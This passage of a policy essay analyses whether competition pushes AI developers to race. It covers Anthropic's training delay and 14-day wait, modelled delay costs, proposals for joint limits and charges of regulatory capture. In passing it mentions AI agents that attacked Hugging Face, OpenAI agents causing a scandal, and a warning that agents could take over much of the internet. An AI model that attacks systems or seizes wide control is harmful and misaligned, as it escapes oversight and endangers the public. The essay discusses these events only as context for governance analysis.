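Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. He calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

### Whether Anthropic's policy required its delay

Appendix A probably didn't require the training delay. Its first condition appears to hold, because Anthropic effectively said on November 10 that it has a highly capable model or soon will. But the delay is required only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in the performance of its Gemini models to AI's help with its research.

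Anthropic hasn't quantified its lead. Its best model led Epoch AI's public index in June, but the index measures performance on tests, and a developer that trails on those tests could still be close to automating research. A lead of two or three months might also be too short to count as "significant" under the policy, which doesn't define the word.

The other promise to delay applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the model is safe. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes rigorous arguments of this kind as an aspiration that the company is still working toward.

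News reports also don't suggest that Anthropic invoked Appendix A. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) doesn't mention the appendix, and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) doesn't mention it either. It describes the delay as proactive and reports that no security incident caused it.

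Anthropic thus appears to have been more careful than it had promised to be, in the situation where its policy promised the least. This is some evidence that the appendix does not fully describe how Anthropic responds to rivals, though the delay may also have put Anthropic at so little disadvantage that competition hardly mattered.

### How much the delays slowed Anthropic

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the developers are to each other. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead.

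Others think the training delay will have a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan relied on. In that model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, also notes that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will help it make up some of the lost time.

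The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Lifland estimates when AI will become dangerous, while Amodei discusses commercial position. A customer choosing a model in March cares about which models are on sale then, so six weeks can matter a great deal to that choice even if it makes little difference to research two years later.

The same distinction applies to the 14-day waiting period. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's research 20 percent faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 2.3 days. This loss recurs with every new model and grows if each is a bigger improvement than the last. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly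 all office work by about four weeks.

Critics consider these numbers far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. His criticism concerns how much caution the world needs, but the small numbers also limit what a pause can show about racing. If pausing sets a developer back only a few days, the developer can do it even when a rival is close. Such a pause is therefore weak evidence of how the developer would treat one that set it back further.

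A delay can also improve safety more than its length suggests. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect its next model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. With 100 more people on this work, six weeks could considerably increase confidence in the model's safety while slowing development only a little, though nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it will.

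### How rivals responded

If Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise is right, we should see rivals take advantage of a developer that slows down. Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, so it is too early to say whether its rivals will. OpenAI's slowdown in August provides partial evidence. Anthropic kept developing its models quickly through October, according to METR's assessment, but its progress had been speeding up since late 2025, so the acceleration can't have been a response to OpenAI's pause. Amodei also responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for everyone to slow down.

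Rivals can also copy one another's caution. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he gives an example from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic over another company because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the other company why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other company usually becomes much more interested in the practice.

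Written policies spread in much the same way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program with four outside organizations. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it also had other reasons. Its agents had just caused a public scandal, and a White House accord on AI had recommended similar steps.

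Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's weaker promises as an excuse to weaken their own. OpenAI hadn't done so by the end of September. In August it announced plans to revise its framework and bring in its new safeguards for monitoring and training. On September 28 it was still working on rules for training runs.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which gives a developer an unusual reason to hurry. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which pushes others to do both. A rival can thus make the same company both faster and more careful. If Anthropic would slow down without rivals to influence, it is racing by the usual definition,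 even if its motive is safety.

### Why developers ask for joint limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would slow down more if others did too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic would do by itself. The second was to set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI wrote in October that it wanted to combine collective action among developers with government measures that change their incentives.

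In July 2026, before the AI companies acted, their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that competitive pressure kept any single developer from slowing down, and asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

These are the requests one would expect from companies in a prisoner's dilemma. On its own, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic would choose 60 to 90 days with no rivals, competition is shortening its wait by 46 to 76 days per model.

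That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a joint limit removes the fear of falling behind and also protects each developer from the others' accidents. Suppose two developers are each considering waiting another month, which would cost each of them $30 million in lost sales. A developer that waited would avoid $20 million in expected damage from its own model. If the other developer waited too, the first would avoid another $20 million, because an accident at either company would drive away customers from both.

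Neither developer would wait alone, because waiting would cost it $30 million and save it only $20 million. Both would support a law that made them both wait, because each would then save $40 million for the same cost. But neither is racing, because neither would wait even if the other went out of business. A developer can therefore support a joint rule solely because it fears its rivals' mistakes, without considering their competitive position.

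Amodei's essays suggest both motives are present. His remark about commercial advantage is consistent with racing. But he also warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet, no matter which company had built it. To tell the motives apart, someone would have to ask Anthropic how long it would wait if no other company could build such a model, and have reason to trust the answer.

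Publicity is another possible motive. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after it first sold shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may attract customers, staff and investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster.

Legal and political pressure explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. OpenAI slowed down after an attack over which California later sued the company, and in June the federal government had asked it to stagger another release. Anthropic said no incident prompted its delay. Amodei also wrote that following the rules should not protect a company from liability, which would be surprising if Anthropic's main aim were protection from lawsuits.

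Critics also accuse the companies of trying to hold back competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". This is when a company bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. A company at or near the front also benefits from any rule that slows everyone equally, because it keeps its position.

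Some details of the plan support the charge. Large companies can pay for audits and outside evaluators more easily than small ones, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. 凤凰网 reports that critics also point to Anthropic's earlier lobbying against some stricter safety rules and against giving the government more power to intervene. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's position on regulating before harm occurs had changed in recent years.

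Other details fit poorly with the charge of self-interest. A waiting period does the most harm to the developer whose models help most with its own research, and that developer may well be Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, although a company writing rules for its own benefit would usually prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws. Anthropic also recommends, in its own policy, sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

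A company can race its rivals while also trying to hold them back. If it asks for a rule because it fears being overtaken, it is responding to its rivals, and the same fear may make it hurry. The charge of regulatory capture is mainly about whether the proposed rules would serve the public, which depends on what they require.

The proposals also show which rivals the developers have in mind. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Delays this short might fit within the American lead, so developers could accept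 them without a deal with China. But Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, which would make an international agreement necessary.

### How much caution competition allows

The pauses of 2026 contradict the claim that competition makes caution impossible. The employees' letter comes close to that claim, but within about four months of its publication, both OpenAI and Anthropic had postponed important training runs without waiting for an agreement.

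They don't contradict the weaker claim that competition reduces the room available, and the testing-time model shows why. Suppose a new model's hacking ability raises its testing time, τ, from four weeks to eight. The delay cost is 1 percent a week, and a close rival adds a 9 percent weekly risk of pre-emption.

| Developer | Testing before | Testing after | Assurance before | Assurance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
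| No rival | 13.0 weeks | 20.8 weeks | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Close rival | 5.0 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The developer with a close rival adds a week and a half of testing, when without the rival it would have added almost eight weeks. The extra testing doesn't make up for the harder problem, so the developer's assurance falls sharply. To outsiders it would still look like a company putting safety first, and in a sense it is. A real pause could likewise be sincere and costly but much too short.

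Anthropic's decision in January may be a better test, because Amodei has said that the delay will continue if the safety work isn't finished. If a rival launches a much stronger model before then and Anthropic starts training with the work incomplete, competition will be the likely reason. If Anthropic extends the delay despite the launch, it will have shown caution just when it had more to lose by waiting. To judge either outcome, outsiders would need a dated list of the work Anthropic had planned to finish by January.
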